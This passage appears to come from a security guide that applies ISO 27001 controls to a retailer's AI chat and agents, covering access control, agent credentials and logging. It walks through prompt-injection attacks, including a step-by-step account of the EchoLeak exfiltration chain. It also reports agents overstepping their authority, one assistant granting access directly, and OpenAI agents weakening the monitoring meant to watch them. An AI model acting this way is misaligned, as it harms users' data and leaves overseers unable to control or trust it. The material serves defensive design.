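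Access tags can be out of date or too coarse. When a support agent changes queues, an index for staff may keep applying her old rights until it is rebuilt. A tag that lets a customer read their own ticket may also expose the name of the neighbour who took in a parcel. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a second permission check, run just before the text reaches the model, that removes details the user is not allowed to see. Such protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

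Another common approach, as *Permit* (2026) notes, is to let the service search everything and then filter the model's answer. A filter that catches phone numbers would still miss "Yes, on Thursday" in reply to a question about whether number 14 expects a delivery this week. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) gives a more deliberate example, in which an attacker gets an email assistant to reveal a project's $7 million revenue by proposing a meeting on 7 May. A filter that looks for sensitive patterns cannot determine whether an answer came from data the user may not read. The neighbour's record may also have gone to the commercial model provider before the filter runs. The retailer therefore shouldn't rely on the filter to enforce access rights.

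An organisation should not rely on telling the model who may see what. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compared prompting, a separate checking step and fine-tuning for making models follow access policies, and found that models still allowed forbidden requests and refused permitted ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to enforce access outside the model because prompt injection can override the model's instructions.

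The remaining design passes the customer's own limited credential to each tool. The chat server exchanges her login session for a token, a short-lived credential that identifies both her and the chat service and allows only reading her orders. The orders system checks the token itself, so it refuses if the model requests the neighbour's order, whatever prompted the request. This also limits the damage from programming errors. A bug in the retrieval filter could expose every customer's passages because the service's own account can read them all, but a token for one customer gives access only to her records.

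The model's token should carry fewer rights than the customer's full login, which also lets her change her address or close her account. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, recommends that an agent working for one person carry both its own identity and that person's. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

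Filtering before retrieval and passing on a limited credential are stronger than filtering the answer because they keep forbidden data away from the model and compare identifiers, which gives the same result every time. The retailer can use the filter for its index and tokens for its live systems, but both check records one at a time. A support agent may be allowed to open every complaint in her queue, yet a summary of all of them might reveal a safety defect the company has not announced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists as an open question how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources.

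### How training removes access rights

A passage in an index can be tagged with its owner's number. Training, however, adjusts one shared set of weights on all the tickets, and no weight belongs to a particular ticket. The model server therefore cannot check permissions when the model uses something it learned in training. Bhatt and colleagues add that a model can disclose restricted information by paraphrasing it.

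Their rule is that a company may give a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user may read every document in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the retailer wants a second model for its staff and has three documents to train it on:

| Document | Support | Finance | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns guide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund decisions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complaint file | Yes | No | No |

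A model for all three departments can learn only from the returns guide. A model for support and finance can also learn from the refund decisions, and a model for support alone can use everything. One way to choose is to multiply the number of documents by the number of departments:

- all three departments: 1 × 3 = 3
- support and finance: 2 × 2 = 4
- support alone: 3 × 1 = 3

By this measure, the model for support and finance is the best compromise. With thousands of documents and overlapping groups, an exact search for the best combination can take too long, so Bhatt and colleagues try each distinct access list as a starting point and keep the best result. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's documents.

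For the customer chat, the rule excludes nearly every raw ticket, because customers may not read each other's tickets. Masking names and numbers (8.11) does not fully solve this, because it would not remove an agent's remark about the company's secret refund threshold.

Rights also change after training. When a support agent moves to another department, an administrator can update her access to the index in a minute, but removing a document's influence from the weights generally requires retraining the model. A company could train a separate add-on for each permission group, but *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this scales poorly when permissions change. That paper and *Permit* both propose controlling permissions inside the model as it generates text. Such methods might reduce leaks, but they depend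 on how the model behaves, so an auditor could not verify them by reading a list of permissions.

The retailer should therefore fine-tune on what every user of the model is allowed to know, such as the returns policy and the usual way to settle a complaint, and use retrieval for facts that belong to particular people. For those facts, it gives up some advantages of fine-tuning, which Bhatt and colleagues note can embed specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval and lower the cost of each answer by shortening the input.

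### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than its user and is tricked into misusing them. The retailer's refund account could become one, because it can instruct the payments system and customers cannot. If a customer gets the model to accept a false claim that her sofa never arrived, she gets a refund she could not have issued herself. Passing on her credential does not help here, because it carries no right to issue refunds. The refund service needs its own authority, and the payments system has to check the delivery record instead of relying on the model's output.

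Prompt injection also lets a third party misuse a model that acts for a user. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose a support agent has an assistant that summarises tickets and can search her whole queue. A customer cannot use this assistant, but his words enter its input when she opens his ticket. If the model follows instructions in the ticket, it does so with her access rights.

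Bhatt and colleagues argue that a malicious request may look identical to a legitimate one, since an attacker might ask for the same revenue figure as a manager. They therefore propose checking the access rights of everyone in the exchange. When the assistant drafts a reply to a customer, for example, it may use only material that both the customer and the support agent may read, unless the agent expressly agrees to share more.

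A model acting for a user can also overstep its authority without an attacker's involvement. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly.

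Gateways can also become confused deputies. The retailer's gateway holds the provider keys so that the agents never receive them, which protects the keys from theft. But if the gateway attaches a key to any request from any agent, a hijacked agent can use the key without stealing it. Thakker recommends giving each agent its own identity at the gateway, with minimal rights and a list of permitted destinations.

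### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which moved data as follows:

1. An outsider emailed an employee. This required no account at the company and no access to Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about her work. Copilot could read her emails and the files open to her, and it retrieved the outsider's email along with internal material.
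3. The model followed instructions in the email and put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside pages on request.
5. The Teams service requested the address from the outsider's server, and the confidential text went with it.

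Copilot read only what the employee could have opened herself, so filtering by her rights before retrieval, or giving Copilot a token limited to those rights, would still have allowed every read in this chain. The outsider had no reading rights, but he could influence how Copilot used hers. Displaying the answer also gave him a way to get data out of the company, which an access matrix of files and users would not have listed.

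The company could have broken the chain by keeping outside email and confidential files out of the same model input, or by preventing answers from loading external content. The participant check proposed by Bhatt and colleagues would have worked only if it counted the author of a retrieved email as a participant. Copilot would then need the employee's consent to combine a supplier's email with an internal price list, which would be a severe restriction.

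Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the vulnerability became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when users connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the data came from the provider's servers, so a company watching its own network might have seen nothing.

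In two prominent cases from 2026, agents exceeded their authority during security tests without being prompted by an outsider's email. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of a UK AI Security Institute challenge. Their test environment allowed them to reach the internet. In the other case, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, using working credentials they found, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

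### Identities and credentials for agents

NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly share their passwords with agents, so nobody can tell the agent's actions from the person's. It recommends giving each agent a unique identity and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it. This fits the control on identity management (5.16), which the retailer already applies to its service accounts.

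Whether an agent should act under its own identity alone depends on whom it works for. An agent that sorts incoming tickets works for the business, so Thakker would let it act under its own name, with permission to read the queue and to change only labels and routing. The customer chat works for one customer at a time and should carry that customer's identity as well as its own. The retailer can build this with OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs limited access. One extension, Token Exchange, lets an agent act for a user with a token that records both identities. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit a token to one action on one item, such as reading order 1048.

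The token a model uses to act for a user should expire within minutes. NIST also points to methods that bind a token to a secret key held by the requesting program, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. A common mistake is to store a refresh token, which can obtain new tokens for weeks, beside the short-lived one. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) covers US guidance, completed in September, on token lifetimes, cancellation and theft. The guidance was written for federal agencies and cloud providers but also applies to companies' automated services.

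An agent's access rights need review whenever its abilities change. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns of identities that remain after their agents are retired and of agents that gain new abilities while their authorisation stays the same. If the retailer connects its ticket-sorting agent to email, it should review the agent's access (5.18) that day rather than at the end of the quarter.

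On 27 October, NIST published the latest official guidance, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), agents should have distinct, traceable identities and minimal, temporary, revocable access, and people should intervene when the stakes are higher. Stopping a confused deputy takes several of the principles together, including limited delegation and access decisions that do not depend on the model. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and plans a practice guide with worked examples. Its February concept paper excluded plain retrieval systems from the project's scope, so the retailer will probably need to find detailed advice on filtering its index elsewhere.

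### Human approval for refunds

Suppose customers request 2,000 refunds a day through the chat and each approval takes two minutes. If the retailer required a person to approve every refund, the approvals would take about 67 hours of work a day, and staff would start clicking "approve" without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue. If only the 5% of refunds above $100 needed approval, staff would have 100 decisions a day, which would take about three hours and 20 minutes.

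The payments system itself should limit the total refunded for each order and each customer over a longer period, as well as the size of each payment. Otherwise, a customer could claim $600 as six refunds of $100. An instruction in the system prompt would leave enforcement to the model that the customer is trying to persuade.

The approver should see the order, delivery record and amount directly from the retailer's systems, since a prompt injection could distort the model's summary. The approval should cover only that refund and expire if unused. If the connection fails and the agent repeats the request, the payments system should return the original result instead of paying twice. For large sums, the approver should confirm with something the agent cannot operate, such as a physical security key.

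### The cost of narrow rights

Narrow rights can make an agent less useful. Agents are useful partly because they work out for themselves how to complete a task, and nobody can list in advance every system they will need. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, but they do not answer the question. An agent that stops whenever it lacks access also interrupts the people whose work it was supposed to reduce.

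Officials disagree about how much human oversight is needed when an agent acts for a user. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture said he would not give an agent his own privileges, but doubted that agencies had enough staff to keep a person involved at every step. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop.

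The retailer can avoid much of the conflict by separating proposing an action from carrying it out. An agent can draft a refund, a price change or a software update with few rights beyond reading, and the draft takes effect only if it passes the existing approval process. The retailer can also start with low-risk tasks. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the cybersecurity agencies of the US and four allied countries recommend this in joint guidance from May 2026. When the agent needs a right it lacks, the retailer can see from the refused request which right to consider granting, and can grant it for one task instead of permanently.

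Some useful tasks require access to many customers' tickets. For example, an agent can't discover that forty customers have complained about the same hinge without reading all their tickets. The retailer can give this job to a separate agent that reads masked tickets, has no access to email, refunds or the internet, and reports only to the product team. A malicious ticket could still distort the agent's report, but it could not make the agent pay anyone or send the tickets outside the company.

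## Logging: what to record and how to protect the record

Suppose a customer of the furniture retailer complains in December that a stranger knew when her sofa would arrive. The retailer needs a log to find out who read her record, because the access matrix only shows who was supposed to have access.

ISO 27001 covers logging and monitoring in three controls. Control 8.15 (Logging) requires an organisation to produce, store, protect and analyse logs of activities, exceptions, faults and other relevant events. Control 8.16 (Monitoring activities) requires it to watch its networks, systems and applications for unusual behaviour and to assess whether that behaviour is a security incident. A retailer that stores every request but sets no alerts can reconstruct a theft afterwards, but it won't notice one in progress. Control 8.17 (Clock synchronization) requires the organisation to synchronise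 its systems' clocks with approved time sources, so that log entries from different machines can be put in order.

### Security logs, telemetry and training records

Even before it considers security, an AI team usually records telemetry (measurements such as response times, error rates and memory use) to keep the service fast. Engineers often keep the details of only a sample of requests, and delete those within weeks. This works for calculating averages but is a poor basis for an investigation. If the retailer keeps 1% of requests, there is a 1% chance that it kept the one that revealed the sofa's delivery date. If a thief made 100 requests, the chance that the retailer kept at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but it would probably still not know which other records the thief had read.

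Training records list the data version, code, settings and test results for each run that produced a model. The retailer needs them to trace which tickets the team used to train a particular version of the weights. It should keep them while that version is in use and for some time afterwards, because a complaint may arrive after the model is withdrawn.

A security log must record every event within its scope and who caused it. In an AI pipeline, those events include changes to the model as well as conversations with it. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* recommends recording deployments, updates, access permissions, API key use, and who changed the model and when. For example, the training record might show that version 7 passed its tests on Tuesday, and the security log would show which administrator replaced it on Wednesday night.

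One request can add entries to all of these records, and the retailer may well collect them with the same software. It should still set sampling and deletion separately for each record. Otherwise, an engineer who lowers the sampling rate to save money on telemetry may also remove most of the evidence.

### From an investigator's question to a list of fields

A good way to decide what to log is to start from a question an investigator will probably ask, such as "Which users saw customer X's record last month?" The log must record the information needed to answer each part of the question.

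| Field | What the investigator learns | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whose login session the request came from | Every lookup appears to come from the retrieval service |
| Service account | Which program read the record | A customer's request looks the same as a rebuild of the index |
| Model version | Which weights, system prompt and filters were in use | Nobody can repeat the request under the same conditions |
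| Prompt | Whether the user was looking for the record | An accident looks the same as a theft |
| Retrieved document identifiers | Which passages entered the model's input | Someone has to search every answer for X's details |
| Tool calls | What the model read or changed in live systems | The search misses records that came from the orders system |
| Output | What the user received | The investigator can't tell what the model passed on |
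| Time | Whether it happened last month, and in what order | Entries from different systems don't fit together |

These fields will come from several programs: the user's identity from the gateway, the list of returned passages from the index, and the outcome of any refund from the payments system. The chat server should therefore give each request a number that every program includes in its own log entries.

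TechTarget's list of fields is similar, but it also includes whether each action succeeded. A refused request can be the best warning of an attack. If someone tries forty order numbers and is refused each time, a log of successful reads will be empty. TechTarget also recommends recording how the model made its decision. The retailer can store any reasoning the model writes out, but it shouldn't treat this text as evidence of access. The index and the orders system can record what they returned, regardless of what the model later writes.

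Suppose the investigator finds that X's record was split into 14 passages and that 37 requests last month retrieved at least one of them. X made 31 of these requests, a support agent handling her complaint made four, and the other two came from a neighbour's account. The outputs show that one of the neighbour's answers disclosed X's delivery date. The other was about opening hours and disclosed nothing about X, although the model had received text from her record. The retailer still has a fault to fix, because neither of the neighbour's requests should have retrieved X's passages.

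This search would miss two kinds of disclosure. Another customer's ticket may mention X, for example because X took in a parcel, and passages from that ticket will be labelled with the other customer's number. The model may also have learned X's details in training and reproduced them without retrieving anything. To find these cases, the investigator has to search the outputs for X's name, address and phone number. The investigator can then use the model version to find the training records, which show whether X's ticket was in the data.

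### How much space the log needs

Suppose the chat handles 200,000 requests a day and the fields above take up 4 kilobytes for each:

- 200,000 × 4 kilobytes = 800 megabytes a day
- 800 megabytes × 182.5 days = 146 gigabytes over six months

If the retailer also keeps the full text of the retrieved passages, each entry might take 40 kilobytes, and six months of logs would take about 1.46 terabytes, ten times as much. One ordinary disk can hold either amount, but the larger one would cost noticeably more on a log platform that charges by volume. The stronger objection to keeping retrieved text is that it copies large parts of the customer database into the log every day, and most of that text never reached a user.

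Identifiers take far less room, since ten of them at 40 bytes each add 400 bytes to an entry, which fits within the original 4 kilobytes. But they are useful only if the retailer can later find out what each passage contained. Software that rebuilds an index may renumber the passages, so passage 88213 could be a wardrobe complaint in October and a returns label in November. Each identifier should therefore include a version, and the retailer should keep old versions of the passages for as long as it might need to look them up. If X later asks for her data to be erased, the retailer can delete the passages and still know that somebody retrieved them.

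### The gap in Microsoft's Copilot audit log

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot let users read a file without leaving the expected audit entry. Zack Korman, technology chief of the security training company Pistachio, found it on 4 July 2025. He was trying to produce audit entries to test a product and noticed that some were incomplete.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a request to summarise a file normally produced a log entry showing that Copilot had accessed the file for the user. When Korman asked Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it, the entry omitted the file. An employee could therefore have read confidential documents before joining a competitor and left no record of which ones. Korman had first seen the fault by accident, so he concluded that ordinary users had probably triggered it too.

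Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. Copilot's behaviour changed on 10 July, while Microsoft's report tracker still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would complete the fix on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, saying first that customers did not need to do anything and later that it had rated the fault "important" instead of "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason fits Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

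Microsoft also had an earlier warning. Michael Bargury, technology chief of the security company Zenity, described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025). The gap was therefore public for about a year before the fix, and anyone who watched the talk could have exploited it.

The fix appears to work. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 IT Pros, 22 August 2025) describes a test that asked Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record included the files Copilot had consulted. The test covered only one prompt on one system, but the prompt was close to the wording that had caused the fault.

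No fix can restore the missing entries. If a company used Copilot before 18 August 2025, it can't conclude that nobody opened a file through Copilot just because the log has no record of it. The same is true of events from before logging began, but in that case the company would at least know that the records were missing.

Korman does not explain the cause. The pattern suggests that the software took the list of files from the references in the answer, so removing a reference also removed the file from the log. Whatever the cause, the retailer can avoid this fault by having the index write a log entry whenever it returns a passage, before the model produces any text, so that no request to the model can change the entry.

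The retailer can also test its log as it tests its backups. Once a week, a program could ask the chat about a fictional customer in several ways, with and without references, and check that each request produces the right log entry. Korman in effect ran this test by accident. For software that the retailer rents, the test would also be part of monitoring the supplier's service (5.22).

### Alerts and clocks

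Someone has to act on the log, and the most useful alerts are for events that should never happen. For example, a customer's session should never retrieve a passage tagged with another customer's number, so the retailer can investigate every occurrence. A support agent may legitimately open many records, so the retailer has to base an alert on how many she opens compared with her usual workload.

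Alerts on anything that looks unusual soon become unmanageable. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of 200,000 requests a day, it raises 1,000 false alarms, which take 50 hours to review at three minutes each. The retailer would do better to start with a few exact rules and use the detector's scores to decide which other entries to sample.

Clock errors can make a correct sequence of events look like a violation. Suppose a manager approves a refund at 10:00:40 and the payments system pays it five seconds later. If that system's clock is 90 seconds slow, its log entry will show 09:59:15, and the refund will seem to have come before the approval. Control 8.17 prevents this by having both systems synchronise with the same reference time.

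Time zones cause similar confusion even when the clocks are accurate. When European clocks went back on 25 October 2026, an hour of local time occurred twice, so a log entry marked 02:30 in Berlin could refer to either of two times. The retailer should record times in UTC or include the local time's offset from UTC.

### Keeping the log out of the system's reach

A program that can change its own log can hide what it has done. An attacker who takes over the model server gets its permissions, and if these include deleting log entries, will probably delete the ones that show the break-in. This matters especially for the gateway, which most requests pass through, because hostile code can arrive in a routine update, as it did with the LiteLLM gateway in 2026. The risk also exists without an outside attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring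 meant to watch them.

The retailer can give each program permission to add entries to a separate log store, but not to read, change or delete them. The store should have different administrators from the servers, since someone who controls both a server and its log can remove traces from both. Programs should also send entries immediately. If the model server sends them only every five minutes, an attacker has up to five minutes to erase the first signs of the attack.

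A hash chain makes tampering inside the store visible. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 501. An attacker with full control of the store could recalculate every hash from that entry onwards, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the store's administrators can't change. An altered chain then won't match the copy.

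These measures protect entries that the log store has already received, but they can't prevent a hijacked server from sending false entries or none at all. The retailer can detect false entries by comparing records from systems that an attacker would have to take over separately. If the gateway counted 200,000 requests yesterday and the model server recorded 199,940, someone should look for the other 60. To detect a server that has stopped sending entries, the retailer can have each program send a short signal every minute and set the monitoring system to raise an alert when one doesn't arrive.

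Logging prompts requires care because users control their text. If the log is a plain text file with one entry per line, a customer could type a line break followed by a fake entry for an approved refund. A structured format prevents this because software treats the whole prompt as a single value. If the retailer uses a model to review its logs, an entry may also contain a prompt injection aimed at that model. The reviewing model should be able to raise alerts, but not close them or change the logging settings.

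The retailer also has to decide what happens when the log store is full or unreachable. It could let the chat keep answering questions about opening hours, holding the log entries in a temporary queue, but block refunds until the log works again. If refunds continued without a log, an attacker could overload the log store and then steal money unseen.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is more specific about logs than ISO 27001, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 also requires the logs to record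 at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

Articles 19 and 26(6) cover how long to keep the logs. Article 19 applies to the provider, which puts the system on the market, and Article 26(6) to the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

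The words "under its control" leave a gap when a deployer uses a model on the provider's servers, because the provider may hold all the logs. The deployer should then get a right of access to them in its contract (5.20), or it may have little to examine after an incident.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation in July moved the date, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the new dates are:

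- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain all three articles. Systems already on the market get further relief. Cooley explains that if at least one unit of a model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design.

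The retailer's chat answers questions about furniture, so it is probably not a high-risk system. If the retailer also used AI to rank job applicants, that system would probably fall under the December 2027 rules. Building the logging before then makes sense because the retailer would otherwise have to add it to a system already in use.

### The draft standards on AI logging

The technical detail is supposed to come from two standards. ISO/IEC 24970 will describe AI system logging in general, and a European standard, EN 18229-1, will build on it and link it to Article 12. A company that follows the European standard should eventually be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO and the European standards bodies divide the work this way to avoid developing the same material twice.

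According to the latest dated evidence, ISO/IEC 24970 has not yet been published as a standard. Smith reported in June 2026 that it had just reached the final draft stage. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's standards portal, still listed ISO/IEC 24970 and EN 18229-1 as under development. The European catalogue gives planned publication dates of 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1. If those dates hold, companies will have about six months to apply the standards before the first deadline.

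An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives a good idea of the contents. Like ISO 27001, it bases the choice of what to log on risk, which the organisation has to consider when deciding which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to record. The draft lists possible triggers, including user requests and their outcomes, software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, signs of bias, declining model performance and human intervention. It also allows the logging software to run outside the AI system, so the separate log store described above would fit.

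Logging must make it possible to trace connections between events where the risk requires it and the technology allows it. Entries should have time stamps and, as far as possible, follow the order in which the events occurred. The documentation must explain the criteria for choosing which events to log, the accuracy of the time stamps, any limits imposed by privacy or storage, and what the system does when logging fails.

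According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so any fixed list of fields may omit something important. For example, the retailer might discover in its second month that customers are pasting in photographs of invoices, which its log records only as "attachment". It should therefore review the list after every incident and every new feature.

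The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), defines "traceability" under Article 12 more narrowly, as the ability of an authority or provider to use the logs to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A company with a high-risk system has to design its log for both traceability and security, because a log that meets this definition could still fail to show who saw customer X's record, and a log that shows this could contain nothing about declining accuracy.

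The same draft links retention to the harm a system could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. For a recruitment tool, that might take much longer than six months, since a rejected applicant may learn only years later that the tool had a fault. Long retention may be justified in that case, but it also means keeping information about every other applicant.

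### Three leaks of conversation logs

Logs need at least as much protection as the systems they describe. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without logging in. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys. An attacker could also have changed the entries, because the database accepted commands from outsiders. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz contacted the company.

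In January 2026, *Wired* reported that the researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis had signed in to the web portal of Bondu, a maker of AI toys, with an ordinary Google account and found that they could read other families' transcripts. The portal held more than 50,000 conversations between children and their toys. It required a Google login but did not restrict which transcripts a visitor could open, so access restriction (8.3) failed although authentication worked.

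Another store of conversations, containing more than 144,000 chat logs, was discovered in August 2026 at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many AI models. Like the retailer's gateway, such a service handles conversations from many applications, so its log can expose people who have never heard of the company that keeps it.

The three figures don't show which leak was worst. DeepSeek's million entries were lines in a log, and one conversation can produce many lines. One conversation with a child may be more sensitive than a thousand questions about spreadsheets. But each company had gathered its conversations in one place, where one mistake exposed all of them. The DeepSeek leak also shows why keys and passwords should never enter a log. The retailer can have its logging software remove anything in the format of a known key before writing an entry.

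### Complete records and data minimisation

European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Investigators want more data kept for longer, because nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. Dhiman's (2026) advice to hospitals in *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* reflects this conflict. He argues that a hospital must be able to reconstruct who accessed which patient data through an AI system, including the prompts and retrieved text, which logging designs frequently omit. For an assistant that works with patient records, he also recommends disabling or redacting the logging of prompts and answers. Disabling it completely would make the reconstruction impossible, so of the two options, only redaction can serve both aims.

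Complete records also carry a legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly. This is a reason to delete logs on a fixed schedule, but a poor reason to leave out file names, because without them a company couldn't find out what a dishonest employee had read. The Copilot fault caused this same problem.

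The retailer's main ways to reduce the conflict are to mask personal data, delete old entries, store the text of conversations separately from the facts about them, and log who reads the logs.

#### Masking

The retailer can mask prompts before storing them, as it does with its training tickets (8.11), so that a thief who copies the log gets much less. But simple placeholders can destroy the evidence. If the investigator finds "Your delivery contact is [PHONE]" in the neighbour's conversation, she can't tell whether the number belonged to X.

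A keyed hash solves this. The software combines each phone number with a secret key and stores the resulting code instead of the number. The same number always produces the same code, so the investigator can compute the code for X's number and search for it. The key has to stay outside the log store. With an ordinary hash, a thief could try every ten-digit number, and a computer that tests a billion a second would finish in ten seconds.

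Masking software also misses some personal data, so the retailer should assume that masked logs still contain some. The software will recognise a phone number more reliably than "the blue house opposite the church". It may also garble the wording of a prompt injection that an investigator needs to see.

#### Deletion

Control 8.10 (Information deletion) requires organisations to delete information they no longer need. It is the only one of the four measures that removes the data altogether, and it also protects against leaks that nobody has anticipated. The drawback is that an organisation may discover an incident after deleting the evidence.

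Keeping the text of conversations for thirty days is too short for the investigator's question. If she asks on 31 August about everything that happened in July, the oldest entries are 61 days old. Ninety days would cover all of July and leave about a month for delays.

The retailer can mostly reconcile deletion with a log that nobody may change by storing each day separately and deleting whole days as they expire. When a single customer asks for erasure, it can destroy that customer's encryption key, provided it has encrypted each customer's text with a separate key. The unreadable text stays in place, so the hash chain remains intact. This also covers encrypted backups, as long as the key isn't in them. The commercial model provider may keep its own copies, which the retailer has to deal with in the contract.

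#### Separate stores

Most investigations start with facts about a conversation, such as who made the request, when, and which passages it retrieved. The retailer can keep this metadata in one store and the text of the conversation in another, linked by a request number. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft similarly leaves prompts and answers out of its main audit log for privacy and security reasons, and that authorised staff obtain them through a separate tool for legal and compliance investigations.

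Office 365 IT Pros found that Microsoft had begun to store some of the Copilot text in Base64, which is an encoding, not encryption. Anyone who has the record can easily decode it, so the protection comes from restricting who can open the store.

Suppose metadata takes up 0.5 of the 4 kilobytes in each entry and text the other 3.5. If the retailer keeps metadata for a year and text for 90 days, the two stores will hold about 37 and 63 gigabytes. More importantly, a thief who copies the text will get 18 million exchanges instead of the 73 million in a full year's text. The metadata is still sensitive, because it can show that a particular employee opened a particular customer's complaint at midnight, but it doesn't include what the customer wrote.

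| Store | Contents | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | User, service account, model version, document identifiers, names of tools, time | One year | Security team |
| Text | Masked prompts and outputs, details of tool calls | 90 days | An investigator, for one case, with a second person's approval |
| Access to the logs | Who searched or opened entries, when, and for which case | Two years | Internal auditors |

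These periods are one reasonable choice for a furniture shop. A hospital might keep metadata longer and text for less time. A company with a high-risk system under the AI Act would have to check that it keeps text for at least the required six months, because prompts and outputs may be part of the logs it must keep.

#### Logged access to the logs

The last row of the table is there because the people who investigate misuse can also commit it. A member of the security team could look up a former partner's conversations in the logs, and the customer database would have no record of the search. If the log store records every search and requires a case number for each one, an auditor can compare the searches with the open cases.

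An access record does little against outsiders. At DeepSeek and Bondu, it could have helped show whether anyone besides the researchers had read the conversations, but it would not have kept anyone out. The record also stores investigators' search terms. If an investigator searches for X's full name and address, those details will stay in the record for two years, long after the conversations are gone, so the investigator should search by customer number.

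## Managing vulnerabilities in AI software and in models

The retailer's access limits and logs depend on the software that enforces them. If a flaw in the gateway lets strangers in, they can use the provider keys regardless of the access matrix. Control 8.8 (Management of technical vulnerabilities) covers such flaws. According to ISMS Directory's *Management of technical vulnerabilities*, the control's wording is that an organisation should obtain information about technical vulnerabilities in the systems it uses, evaluate its exposure to them and take appropriate measures.

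The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.8* paraphrases the longer guidance, which amounts to a cycle of five steps:

1. **Know the components.** The inventory records each product's vendor, name and version, where it runs and who is responsible for it.
2. **Learn of flaws.** The organisation follows chosen sources of information, scans its systems, requires suppliers to report flaws and gives outsiders a way to report them.
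3. **Judge the exposure.** Someone checks each report and works out what the flaw could do on this particular system.
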